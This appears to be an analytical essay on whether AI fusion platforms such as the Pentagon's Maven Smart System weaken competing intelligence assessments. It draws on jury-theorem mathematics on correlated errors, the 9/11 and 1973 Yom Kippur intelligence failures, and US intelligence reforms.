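# Competing Intelligence Assessments and the Single AI-Fused Picture

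## Rival intelligence assessments and the single AI-fused picture

Competitive analysis is the practice of having two or more groups judge the same intelligence question separately, either by standing arrangement or because somebody commissions a second opinion. The United States has a standing arrangement in which several of its 18 intelligence agencies form their own views on questions such as whether a foreign government is building a nuclear weapon. It arose partly because the armed services, the diplomats and the White House each wanted analysts who answered to them, and partly on the theory that one group may catch another's mistakes. AI software, by contrast, now merges reports and sensor data from many organizations into one display that many headquarters share. It is an open question whether this removes a check on error or supplies a better one, and much of the evidence is older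 than the software.

### How a report becomes a judgment

*AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate to a service that can go where they cannot. The service does the sensing and interprets the results. Collection is the sensing, as when an officer recruits a source inside a foreign ministry, a satellite photographs missile sites, or a listening post intercepts the calls of people planning an attack. Each of these yields reports, which are not yet judgments. "Twelve trucks left the base at four in the morning" is a report, from which an analyst might judge that the brigade is probably on exercise.

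All-source analysis is the step between the two. An analyst combines every kind of intelligence (human sources, intercepts, imagery, public information), judges how far to trust each item, and writes down what they mean together and with what confidence. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from a Washington think tank, describes the analyst of 2020 as working from several message queues, separate shared drives and hand-kept spreadsheets, none of them connected. Under deadline, such an analyst relies on a few trusted sources and delivers something good enough.

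During coordination, the draft goes to other analysts and agencies with a stake in the question, who object, propose changes and eventually sign off. At delivery, the finished product goes to a president, a minister or a commander. Information is lost along the way. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor, an engineer at Legion Intelligence, lists what should accompany a product at every handoff: the customer's original question, the background of each source, the evidence for and against, earlier judgments on the subject, and a record of human review, including what an AI tool proposed and what the analyst rejected. He worries that an analyst will paste only the body of a report into an AI tool, which works only from what it receives, and that a later reviewer won't know what the analyst left out. His concern is valid even though his company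 has a stake in selling AI to the agencies.

The most formal product of coordination among the US intelligence agencies is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a written judgment. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, runs the process. One of its officers frames the question, the agencies contribute, a draft circulates, and agency representatives review the text together before the heads of the agencies approve it. An agency that cannot accept a sentence can bargain for vaguer wording that all the agencies will accept, which hides the disagreement from the reader, or it can dissent. If it dissents, the estimate names the agency and explains how and why its judgment differs from the majority's. Dissents traditionally appeared in footnotes but now often appear in the body of the estimate, as several agencies' dissents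 did in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programs.

An analytic channel is a route from evidence to decision-maker with its own analysts or model, its own judgment and its own right to report. An agency with that right qualifies, but an office that only supplies data or comments on other people's drafts does not.

### Three assessments and one display

AI fusion is software that uses AI to combine reports and sensor data into one account of who and what is where, and what that means. Its users share this account, called the fused picture. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the official case for it at a public demonstration in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) records him saying that decision-makers used to look at eight or nine systems every day, and "you then fuse it into a single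 visualization tool."

In a hypothetical case, twelve missile launchers leave a garrison at night, and a commander wants to know whether an attack is coming. An imagery agency has satellite photographs of the launchers heading for known firing positions and puts the chance of an attack at 80 percent. A signals agency monitoring the brigade's radios recognizes the call signs from last year's exercise and puts it at 30 percent. A third agency has a source in the defense ministry who reports that officers' leave has been canceled, and it estimates 60 percent. If the commander receives three separate papers, he first notices how far apart the estimates are. He asks why and learns that the call signs match those from last year's exercise.

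Fusion software could instead combine the photographs, the intercepts and the source's report into one red symbol on a map, labeled "missile brigade, deployed, 57 percent likely to attack." (The 57 is the plain average of the three figures. Real systems combine their inputs in more elaborate ways.) No agency gave that estimate, and the commander cannot tell it from a 57 percent on which all three agreed, so he does not know there is a disagreement to ask about. The call signs may still be in the system, and Maven, the platform that Stanley was demonstrating, lets users select and deselect types of data, but a user would first have to suspect that there was something to look for.

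### Separate evidence, separate judgment, separate route

All the evidence in that example went into the software, so the commander lost something other than evidence. "Separateness" covers several things here, and a system can keep one while losing another.

Evidence is separate when the groups draw on different sources, so that a false source misleads only the group that relies on it. Suppose the man in the ministry is fabricating his reports. If they go to only one agency, one assessment out of three is corrupted, but if all three agencies read them, all three assessments may drift upward, even though each agency works in good faith with its own analysts.

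Judgment is separate when different people or models decide what the evidence means. Three agencies can separately run the satellite, the listening post and the ministry source while one model interprets everything they collect. If that model's training has strongly linked night movements to attacks, it may discount the call signs, and no one else will be interpreting them.

An agency has a separate route if it can put its judgment before the decision-maker without the consent of those who disagree. The dissenting footnote in a National Intelligence Estimate exists to protect that ability. Without such a route, the signals agency may have its own intercepts and its own estimate of 30 percent, and the commander may still never hear of it, because the map shows only one symbol per brigade.

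The NIE and the fused display thus tend to fail for different reasons. The agencies behind an estimate share much of their evidence, but each makes its own judgment and has the right to record it. A fused display can draw on dozens of independent sensors and still offer only one interpretation, so its many data feeds make it redundant only in its evidence.

### AI in the analytic agencies

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. He also described AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. He said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts," according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

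Press accounts differ on how independently AI produced the report. Defense One reports only that the CIA used AI to generate it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, though its text says this "may be" the first report of its kind. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it fully autonomous. On timing, Semafor quotes Ellis as promising AI co-workers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, while Defense One says only "coming years." None of the three identifies the report's subject or readers, or mentions whether an analyst checked it before release. The episode is evidence that the CIA was willing to produce a report this way once, but not of the report's quality.

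The plan for AI co-workers matters more than the single report. Key judgments are the short conclusions at the start of an assessment, and many busy readers read nothing else. A tool that drafts them is working very close to the judgment, regardless of who does the thinking. If one tool drafts them in every analytic platform, analysts in different offices may begin from much the same first sentence. Ellis said the CIA wants several vendors because it "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it, a remark he made during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic. His argument was about supply. Using several vendors could also give the agency models that err differently, but nobody seems to have chosen the policy for that purpose. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that by 8 September Ellis was saying the CIA was already giving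 officers advanced models.

Agencies share some of these tools. The trade publication ExecutiveBiz reports in *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* that all 18 agencies use Osiris, a CIA-built generative AI platform that summarizes large amounts of open-source material. The Defense Intelligence Agency also has its own language model, ChatDIA, on a top-secret network. How much analysts rely on either tool is not public. Osiris is still a good example of a shared step that comes before separate judgments, because agencies that disagree about what a summary means can all miss what it left out.

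### The Maven Smart System

The military has gone further toward a single picture. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use software to detect and track objects in surveillance footage. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies, grew out of that project. It now combines such detections with other data on shared maps, tracks targets and recommends weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, describes it as becoming central to a plan to consolidate fragmented command systems into a "unified operating picture."

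On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. The status brings a dedicated line in the defense budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, as DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains. Feinberg also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery, to Stanley's office. (By Palantir's account the geospatial agency had already had a program of record called Maven since 2023. The Pentagon declined to explain how the two transitions differ.)

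It is unclear whether the new designation took effect on time. Eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described it as something Feinberg had directed, and no official confirmation has surfaced since.

Maven's use has grown ahead of the paperwork. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Every combatant command was already using it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A new license has covered the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves, since 1 October. NATO's Allied Command Operations also uses Maven, and Poland signed a contract for it on 27 November, as Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* notes.

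*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's remark that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data. A smaller change in the Marine Corps may matter as much for dissent. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Units use these reports to tell their headquarters what they believe is happening. A unit can presumably still write what it likes, but its account now travels through the same platform as the picture it might want to contradict, so a fault in the platform could affect both.

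Descriptions of what goes into Maven differ slightly by source. Defense officials told Terrill that the military uses it to process about six million pages of text a day, and press descriptions list drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intelligence reports, troop records and logistics. The figure of more than 150 data sources comes from Palantir's own demonstrations, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Palantir is also the source of the assurance, in a Reuters report that Newsmax carried, that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets.

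Official statements also need care, because the officials who make them are promoting the program. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran. That figure measures pace, and he gave no count of misidentified targets. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the geospatial agency, was describing a plan when he said in March that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, with no human hands in that particular dissemination.

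A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a platform for awareness and information-sharing is fundamentally different from a command-and-control platform, on which the military does its targeting directly. The more important uncertainty may be which kind of platform is in use. With an awareness platform, a human still reviews the information before a wrong symbol can lead to a strike.

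### What separate agencies miss

The old arrangement has flaws too. When an agency keeps its evidence to itself, a practice known as stovepiping, others cannot combine it with theirs, which produces its own errors. CSIS argues that AI could surface anomalous or contrary reports that analysts with a small, compartmented set of sources have missed or discounted, and could suggest alternative hypotheses before they reach a conclusion. The brief does not measure what such tools have done, but the mechanism is sound.

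Suppose the signals agency also has an intercept, of no obvious interest, in which a mechanic complains that two of the brigade's launchers are in pieces in his workshop. The imagery agency knows that the brigade owns twelve launchers, and it has counted twelve on the road. Neither agency sees anything odd, but together the two facts mean that two of the vehicles on the road must be decoys, which a brigade on a routine exercise has little reason to bring. The 30 percent estimate now looks too low, and the dissenting agency was probably wrong, even though its reasoning about the call signs was good.

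If the software had shown the mechanic's complaint to all three agencies and let each reassess, it would have caught the decoys without hiding the disagreement. Software that merged the assessments directly into a single red symbol might also have caught the decoys, or it might have averaged away the evidence of them. How much the commander loses by relying on the merged symbol depends on how often the three agencies would have made the same mistake anyway.

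## Why independent judgments catch errors that one judgment misses

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published an essay on majority decisions that contains what is now known as the jury theorem. The theorem applies to an odd number of judges choosing between two possible answers, such as guilty or innocent. Suppose each judge has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the judges err independently, meaning that one judge's error makes another's no more likely. Then the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

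Accuracy rises quickly with the number of judges. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, a majority of five 84 percent and a majority of eleven 92 percent. A majority is wrong only when more than half of the judges are wrong on the same question, which rarely happens if their errors are independent.

Shapley and Grofman note that the theorem reverses when p is below one half. The majority then becomes less accurate as the group grows, and a very large group is almost certain to be wrong. This matters in intelligence because the target may be working hard to deceive analysts. Analysts who are right on most questions can still be wrong on most of those where an adversary has planted evidence, and polling more analysts on those questions only makes the false answer look better supported.

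Equal skill is a less important condition. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) generalized the theorem to judges of unequal skill, for whom it is enough that the average p stays above one half. The effect also turns up outside the mathematics. Miller compared individual and collective answers on a large number of multiple-choice tests and found that the group always did substantially better than its average member. (That is a comparison with the average member, not with the best one.)

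### Why judges who never talk still err together

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), judges who never influence one another may still not be independent, because a common cause can push them all the same way. The fabricating source in the defense ministry was one such cause. Analysts in sealed buildings may also have learned the same method from the same school. They may even share a circumstance unrelated to the question, such as working through the same hot night.

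These common causes limit how much adding judges can help. Suppose that on one question in ten the evidence points clearly the wrong way and misleads most competent people who read it. Adding judges cancels out their individual errors, but the majority will still be wrong on that tenth of the questions, so its reliability levels off at 90 percent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) based a jury theorem on the more defensible assumption that common causes affect the judges, and concluded that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

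### How many judges a group is worth

The loss can be calculated exactly for judges who estimate a quantity. Let N agencies each estimate how many missiles a country has. Each estimate has an error that averages zero over many questions and has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two agencies' errors have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the N variances plus the N(N − 1) covariances, each of which equals rσ². To get the variance of the average, divide by N²:

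variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

M fully independent agencies would have an average with variance σ²/M. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for M gives the effective number of judges:

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

For any positive r, this number never exceeds 1/r, however large N becomes. The variance of the average can also be written as rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N, which shows why. The first term comes from the error the agencies share, which averaging cannot reduce because it is present in every estimate. The second comes from each agency's private errors and shrinks as more agencies join.

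Sixteen agencies whose errors are correlated at r = 0.5 are equivalent to 16/8.5, or about 1.9, independent judges, and adding more agencies of the same kind could never bring the total above 2. If a single agency is typically off by 10 missiles, the average of sixteen independent agencies would typically be off by 2.5, but the average of these sixteen would be off by 7.3. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the sixteen to the equivalent of 6.4 independent judges, a loss of more than half.

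Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the general case, with particular attention to jointly normal errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, that the upper bounds on its precision "tend to be remarkably low," and that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar upper bound for panels of AI models that grade answers. The title of another paper on such panels, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), indicates how low that bound can be in practice.

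The correlation of 0.5 in the example is illustrative and was not measured from real agencies. It could arise if agencies behaved like the judges in the "opinion leader" model from the jury literature, who each copy a leader's answer with some probability c and otherwise decide alone. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) translates such models into ordinary correlations. In the simplest version, where the leader is no more accurate than anyone else, a follower's errors correlate with the leader's at c, and two followers' errors correlate with each other at c². If agencies adopted a lead agency's view on about seven questions in ten, which is not an implausible rate, their errors would therefore correlate with one another at roughly 0.5.

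Measuring r, the correlation between experts' errors, requires questions whose answers are now known. In their work on expert panels, Cooke and Kallen score each expert 1 when the expert's middle estimate was above the true value and −1 when it was below, then correlate those scores between experts. In one study they tabulate, every expert's errors correlated positively with those of the others. Measuring r is harder for intelligence agencies because many of their questions never get a clear answer.

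Yes-or-no judgments need a slightly different calculation. Krishna Ladha extended the jury theorem to correlated votes in 1992. As Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate his result, the probability that the majority is right is at least d²/(V + d²). Here d is the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the group, and V is the variance of the number of correct votes. For equally good judges, this floor reduces to

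(p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/M]

where M is the same effective number as before. If each judge is right 80 percent of the time, sixteen independent judges have a floor of 90 percent. At r = 0.5 the floor drops to 51 percent, and endless further judges would raise it only to 53.

Ladha's formula uses only the correlations between pairs of judges, so its floor can lie far below the true probability of a correct majority. Sixteen independent judges of that quality produce a correct majority more than 99 percent of the time. The formula guarantees a minimum and should not be read as a forecast. Negative correlation raises the floor, so judges who tend to fail on different questions are more valuable than judges whose errors are unrelated. Kaniovski (2008) proved that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size.

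### What one outsider adds

The sixteen agencies together are as precise as 1.9 independent judges. Adding one outsider who is as good as each agency, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise that number to 2.9, because precision (one divided by the variance) adds up when errors are unrelated. Adding a seventeenth agency like the others would raise it by less than 0.01.

The group gets this benefit only if somebody weights the outsider's judgment properly. The best combination gives the outsider about 35 percent of the weight and each of the sixteen others about 4 percent. A plain average of all seventeen gives the outsider only 6 percent, which lowers the total from 2.9 to 2.1 and loses most of what the outsider added.

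Even an outsider whose typical error is nearly three times the insiders' would add as much as an unlimited number of further insiders. This is a strong case for keeping a small, odd, somewhat less accurate agency in the system, but it depends on the outsider's errors really being unrelated to the insiders'. An office that reads the same cables and uses the same model counts as a seventeenth insider, wherever it sits. Setting the weights also requires knowing r at least roughly, and a reader who overestimates an outsider's independence will give too much weight to a weaker judge.

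### Averaging and alarm

The formulas so far merge the judges' answers to make the final answer less wrong. A reader can also keep the answers separate and treat disagreement between them as a warning that something needs checking, even if nobody yet knows what.

If three analytic channels each get 20 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong and they judge independently, all three are wrong together on 0.8 percent of questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they are copies of one another, they never disagree, and all three are wrong together on 20 percent of questions. The middle column below describes channels that behave as copies on a random half of questions and judge independently on the other half, so r is 0.5.

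| Three channels, each wrong 20% of the time | Independent | r = 0.5 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80% |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |
| Channels split | 48% | 24% | 0% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 98.5% | 86.3% | 80% |
| One channel's errors that another contradicts | 96% | 48% | 0% |

The majority's accuracy falls by less than five percentage points from the first column to the second, which a headquarters might never notice, but errors with no warning become thirteen times as common. A test that scores only the final answer would therefore miss most of the damage. The bottom row concerns a commander who relies on one channel and uses the other two as a check. With independent channels, 96 percent of the errors in the channel he relies on come with a visible contradiction, compared with fewer than half when the channels are half-copied.

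Correlation also makes unanimity hard to interpret. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a panel that is unanimously wrong looks exactly like one that is unanimously right. They also cite experiments in which people, alone and in small groups, often treated correlated signals as if they were independent. Someone who did this would mistake the 86 percent in the middle column for 98.5 percent.

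A split, by contrast, always shows that at least one channel is wrong, though not which one. When two channels answer yes and one answers no, one vote on each side cancels, leaving the reliability of a single channel. In the first column, the majority is therefore right in 80 percent of such splits. The reader should be about as confident as if he had asked only one agency, and much less confident than after a unanimous answer.

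The inference is weaker for probabilities, because the estimates of 80 and 30 percent for the missile brigade could both be sound if they were based on different evidence.

Most of these alarms are false, however. Three good, independent channels split on 48 percent of questions, and in four out of five splits a thorough check would only confirm the majority. A check that always settles the matter is worth making if its drawbacks are less than a fifth as bad as a wrong answer. A phone call to the dissenting agency before a missile strike easily meets that standard, but a day's delay may not if missiles are already in the air.

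Larger panels make the problem worse. Sasahara and his co-authors count a panel as visibly split when at least two advisers stand on each side. By that measure, twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time split on about 61 percent of questions, even though their majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time. With advisers who are right 70 percent of the time, splits become at least as common as correct majorities once the panel reaches fourteen. A reader who sees a split on most questions has little reason to investigate any particular one, and may stop looking. (That last step is plausible, but Sasahara and colleagues leave the effect of visible dissent on readers to future experiments.)

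The size of the split helps a reader decide which disagreements to examine. In that panel of fourteen, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent when the vote is 8 to 6. A display that showed the margin would let a busy reader skip a lone objection on a minor matter and stop at a close vote on a serious one. A lone objection from an outsider with separate evidence deserves more attention than a single vote would normally get, for the reasons in the previous example.

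Too little disagreement is also a warning sign. For three channels that are each wrong with probability p, the split rate is 3p(1 − p)(1 − r), so it falls linearly as the correlation r between their errors rises. Channels that are each wrong 20 percent of the time would split on nearly half of questions if their errors were independent. If they split on only a quarter, r is about 0.5. Sasahara's group calls such a shortfall a "dissent deficit" and cautions that easy questions and unequal skill can also produce one, so an auditor would have to rule those out before concluding that the errors are correlated.

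### Pooled evidence and pooled opinions

A defender of AI fusion can reply that all of this compares one set of opinions with another, when the raw evidence should be combined instead. An ideal reasoner given all the evidence could work out what each agency would have concluded from its own share. It could therefore always reproduce the agencies' average and would depart from it only when it had a better answer, so no average of partial opinions could beat it.

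In principle, one reasoner with all the evidence can judge much more accurately than several agencies that each have part of it. Suppose that one in ten factories of a certain type makes missiles and the rest make tractors. Three agencies each learn one fact about a particular factory. Satellite photographs show unusually long railway cars, an intercept reveals an order for a special steel, and a source says that the workers sign secrecy pledges. Each fact is four times as common at missile factories as at tractor factories, and the three are otherwise unrelated. Each agency starts from odds of 1 to 9 that the factory makes missiles, multiplies by four and gets 4 to 9, or 31 percent. The average is also 31 percent, and all three agencies would vote for tractors, even though their analysts are competent and independent. A reasoner with all three facts multiplies by four three times and gets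 64 to 9, or 88 percent, so the factory probably makes missiles.

A reader who noticed that each agency had started at 10 percent and moved up to 31 might work out the combined figure of 88 percent. But that works only if the agencies moved for different reasons. If all three were reacting to the same report about the railway cars, 31 percent would be correct, and multiplying the three increases in odds would count that report three times. The reader can't tell from the percentages alone whether the agencies had different reasons or the same one. No formula would help in cases like the earlier example of the decoy launchers, where neither the mechanic's complaint nor the count of twelve vehicles had changed anyone's estimate.

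A real fusion system may not be ideal. Suppose that, after a sabotage scare, the government has ordered all its heavy factories to stockpile the steel, use the long railway cars and make their workers sign pledges. The three facts are now equally common at both kinds of factory, so they no longer help to tell them apart, and the correct figure is still 10 percent. A fusion system whose model predates the order would report 88 percent. More data of this kind would increase the error, with six such facts raising the estimate to 99.8 percent. If the separate agencies had all missed the order too, they would each have estimated 31 percent. They would also have been wrong, but less confident, because the evidence was divided among them.

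So the choice depends on how often the pooled system's assumptions fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system is right 95 percent of the time when its assumptions hold and 10 percent of the time when they don't, while the majority of the three independent channels above is right 89.6 percent of the time regardless. The pooled system is then more accurate only if its assumptions fail on fewer than about 6 percent of questions. A defender of fusion has to believe that such failures are rare or that somebody will notice them, and an adversary who has studied the system will try to cause failures that go unnoticed.

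Agencies can also pool evidence while judging it separately. According to the encyclopedia's article on jury theorems, sharing sources during deliberation makes people's judgments more alike, and so somewhat less independent, but it usually makes each person better informed. Deliberation can also go wrong, as when a misleading source spreads or everybody follows the first confident speaker. In the factory case, suppose that all three agencies receive all three facts, and one employs an analyst who follows the country's tractor industry and has read the government's order. Two agencies would report 88 percent and the third 10 percent, and the reader would have a reason to ask the third agency what it knew about secrecy pledges.

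## Sharing evidence without merging judgment: how agencies are organized

The three agencies in the last factory example shared every fact and still judged separately, which takes deliberate organization. After a disaster, governments have tended to fix either the sharing of facts or the separation of judgment, sometimes weakening the other. Before September 2001, US agencies kept facts from one another. In October 1973, Israel had most of the facts in one place, but only one organization there had the standing to interpret them.

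### Two hijackers and a database search

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report traced how the government lost track of two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, learned that several men linked to al-Qaeda would meet in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. It had only first names, among them Khalid and Nawaf. Older intercepts in its database would have suggested that Nawaf was Nawaf al-Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid. The NSA saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and no agency asked it to research the names.

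The CIA identified Khalid as Mihdhar and learned in January 2000 that he had a US visa. It did not tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist. Its officers lost the group in Bangkok. In March the CIA learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January, and again it did not tell the FBI or the State Department. The State Department had a record of a visa for Hazmi, issued in the same city as Mihdhar's and at almost the same time, but nobody had given it a reason to check.

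On 11 June 2001 CIA and FBI officers met in New York to discuss the bombing of the warship USS Cole. A CIA analyst there knew more about Mihdhar than the FBI agents did, but he volunteered nothing, and later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and landed in New York on 4 July. An FBI officer working at the CIA pieced the story together in late August. The FBI then assigned the search for Mihdhar to one inexperienced agent as a routine matter, with thirty days to complete it. Less than three weeks later Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

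The chain is easier to see in hindsight than it was for officers who were handling many other names. Still, the Commission thought that a better search might have found the two men, and that the government could have detained them. Most of the missing steps took no insight, because they only required someone who had a name to ask someone who had a file.

### One estimate for the whole country

Israel's military intelligence directorate was not similarly short of facts in 1973. It collected much of the country's intelligence and also wrote the national estimate. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran agents but had no real assessment staff, and the foreign ministry's research department was too weak to compete.

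The directorate relied on an assumption, which Israelis came to call "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Good intelligence had supported this, but President Anwar Sadat decided in late 1972 to fight without those weapons. The directorate was still using the assumption after it had stopped being true, as the fusion system was when it missed the order to tractor factories.

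In the spring of 1973 the Israeli army prepared for an attack that the Military Intelligence Directorate considered unlikely. None came, which made the directorate's judgment harder to challenge. When Egyptian forces massed along the Suez Canal that autumn, the directorate explained the buildup as an exercise. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the southern command, wrote in a paper at the start of October that the exercise could be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not forward it. On 5 October the directorate listed many signs of offensive preparation but still concluded that war was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

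The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the supreme court. In 1974 the commission recommended ending the monopoly by adding analytic channels. The Mossad would get a research unit, the foreign ministry a stronger one, and the prime minister a personal intelligence adviser. Military intelligence also set up its own devil's-advocate unit.

Creating new assessment bodies helps only if they think differently. Israel had several such bodies when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, but military intelligence and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had both believed that Hamas was deterred, and their agreement had seemed to confirm that view.

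### What duplication buys

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in a 1969 article on redundancy in public administration, when reformers treated two offices with the same task as waste. He observed that engineers build in spare parts because a system with backups can be more reliable than any of its components. The chance that every part fails falls exponentially as backups are added, but only if one part can fail without disabling the next. An organization chart with two offices on it does not show whether they meet that condition.

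Landau's argument leaves open how the duplicates should be connected. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz addressed this in 1986 by comparing two structures for fallible deciders. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a "polyarchy", any one decider can approve it alone. They had investment projects in mind, but the model also fits warnings. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 warnings are true, and two desks, judging independently, each pass on 80 percent of the true warnings and 20 percent of the false ones.

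| Arrangement | True warnings delivered | False warnings delivered |
|---|---|---|
| One desk | 80 | 180 |
| Both desks must approve | 64 | 36 |
| Either desk may send | 96 | 324 |

A hierarchy misses 36 true warnings and parallel desks miss only 4, but the parallel desks also deliver 288 more false alarms, or nine for every extra true warning. They are the better choice if missing an attack is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If only ten of the thousand warnings are true, the parallel desks deliver 99 more false alarms for each extra true warning. A prime minister who receives some 350 false alarms may also stop reading the warnings.

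Siman-Tov's paper had to go up through a hierarchy and did not reach the cabinet. If lieutenants had been allowed to write directly to the cabinet, his paper would have arrived, but so would the papers of every other lieutenant who was worried. If the two desks are copies of each other, the choice of structure makes no difference, because both structures pass on exactly what one desk would.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents and near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, explained why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. People may watch less carefully when they know someone else is watching too. In the example, if both parallel desks relax and each catches 55 percent of true warnings, together they catch just under 80 percent, slightly fewer than one diligent desk. Backups can also encourage risk-taking, and a hidden cause can disable both the backup and the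 part it backs up. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals at each joint of its booster rockets, and some managers regarded the second as insurance. Cold weather on the morning of the 1986 launch stiffened both seals.

Sagan's objection applies to the 9/11 case too. Several agencies were following al-Qaeda, and each could assume that another was following Mihdhar. Adding agencies would not have helped unless one had clear responsibility for him.

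Richard Betts, another political scientist, went further in a 1978 article, arguing that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence before a surprise attack is usually ambiguous, and leaders bring their own beliefs to it. Each reform also has drawbacks. Centralizing can suppress a minority view, while multiplying advocates may give a leader so many views that he picks the one he already held. Issuing more warnings reduces surprises, but people learn to ignore them. Betts concluded that reform can improve results at the margin and that governments should also plan to survive being wrong.

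This is a good reason to distrust any structure presented as a cure, but some structures are still better than others. With a searchable file, analysts could have connected Nawaf to his surname, regardless of what the president believed.

### The 2004 act

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 in response to both the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgments on Iraq's weapons. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and an office, usually called ODNI, to support the director. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) quotes a Senate staff member who helped draft the law and traced its standards for analytic integrity and its analytic ombudsperson to the Iraq failure.

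The act therefore had two purposes that were in tension. It directed the new chief to get agencies to share information, but also to ensure that they regularly conduct competitive analysis and that policymakers hear about differences in judgment. In principle, one office could do both by making evidence available across agencies and overseeing their debates about it.

The central office seems to have done better at helping agencies share information. Steven Cash, a former CIA and Homeland Security official who now leads a group critical of President Trump's intelligence policies, credits the agencies with important advances in information sharing since 2001, according to WXXI News' *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026). Curlee, a former CIA analyst, and Feinberg, a former FBI official, call the improvement in analytic standards marginal. But they credit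 a directive that gave all agencies a common vocabulary for probabilities, because it made conflicting conclusions easier to compare. It is useful for a central office to standardize these terms, because if one agency uses "likely" to mean 60 percent and another uses it to mean 85 percent, a reader may wrongly conclude that they agree.

The same office can also pressure analysts over their judgments. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council assessed that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States, contrary to the administration's claims. Curlee and Feinberg write that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, pressed the council's head to "rethink" the assessment, and that Gabbard removed the council's head when he refused. Nextgov's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025) reports that she fired two of the council's top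 officials that May. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes John Sipher, a former CIA officer who wants to dismantle ODNI, as telling readers of the Bulwark that an office built to prevent fragmentation had become "another perch" for politicizing intelligence.

### The cuts of August 2025

Gabbard announced "ODNI 2.0" on 20 August 2025. ODNI (2025) promised to shrink the office by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year, while keeping it as the "central hub for intelligence integration." ODNI's accompanying *Fact Sheet* justified the changes by saying that the office had grown far beyond its mandate and that leaks and political bias had damaged the agencies' work.

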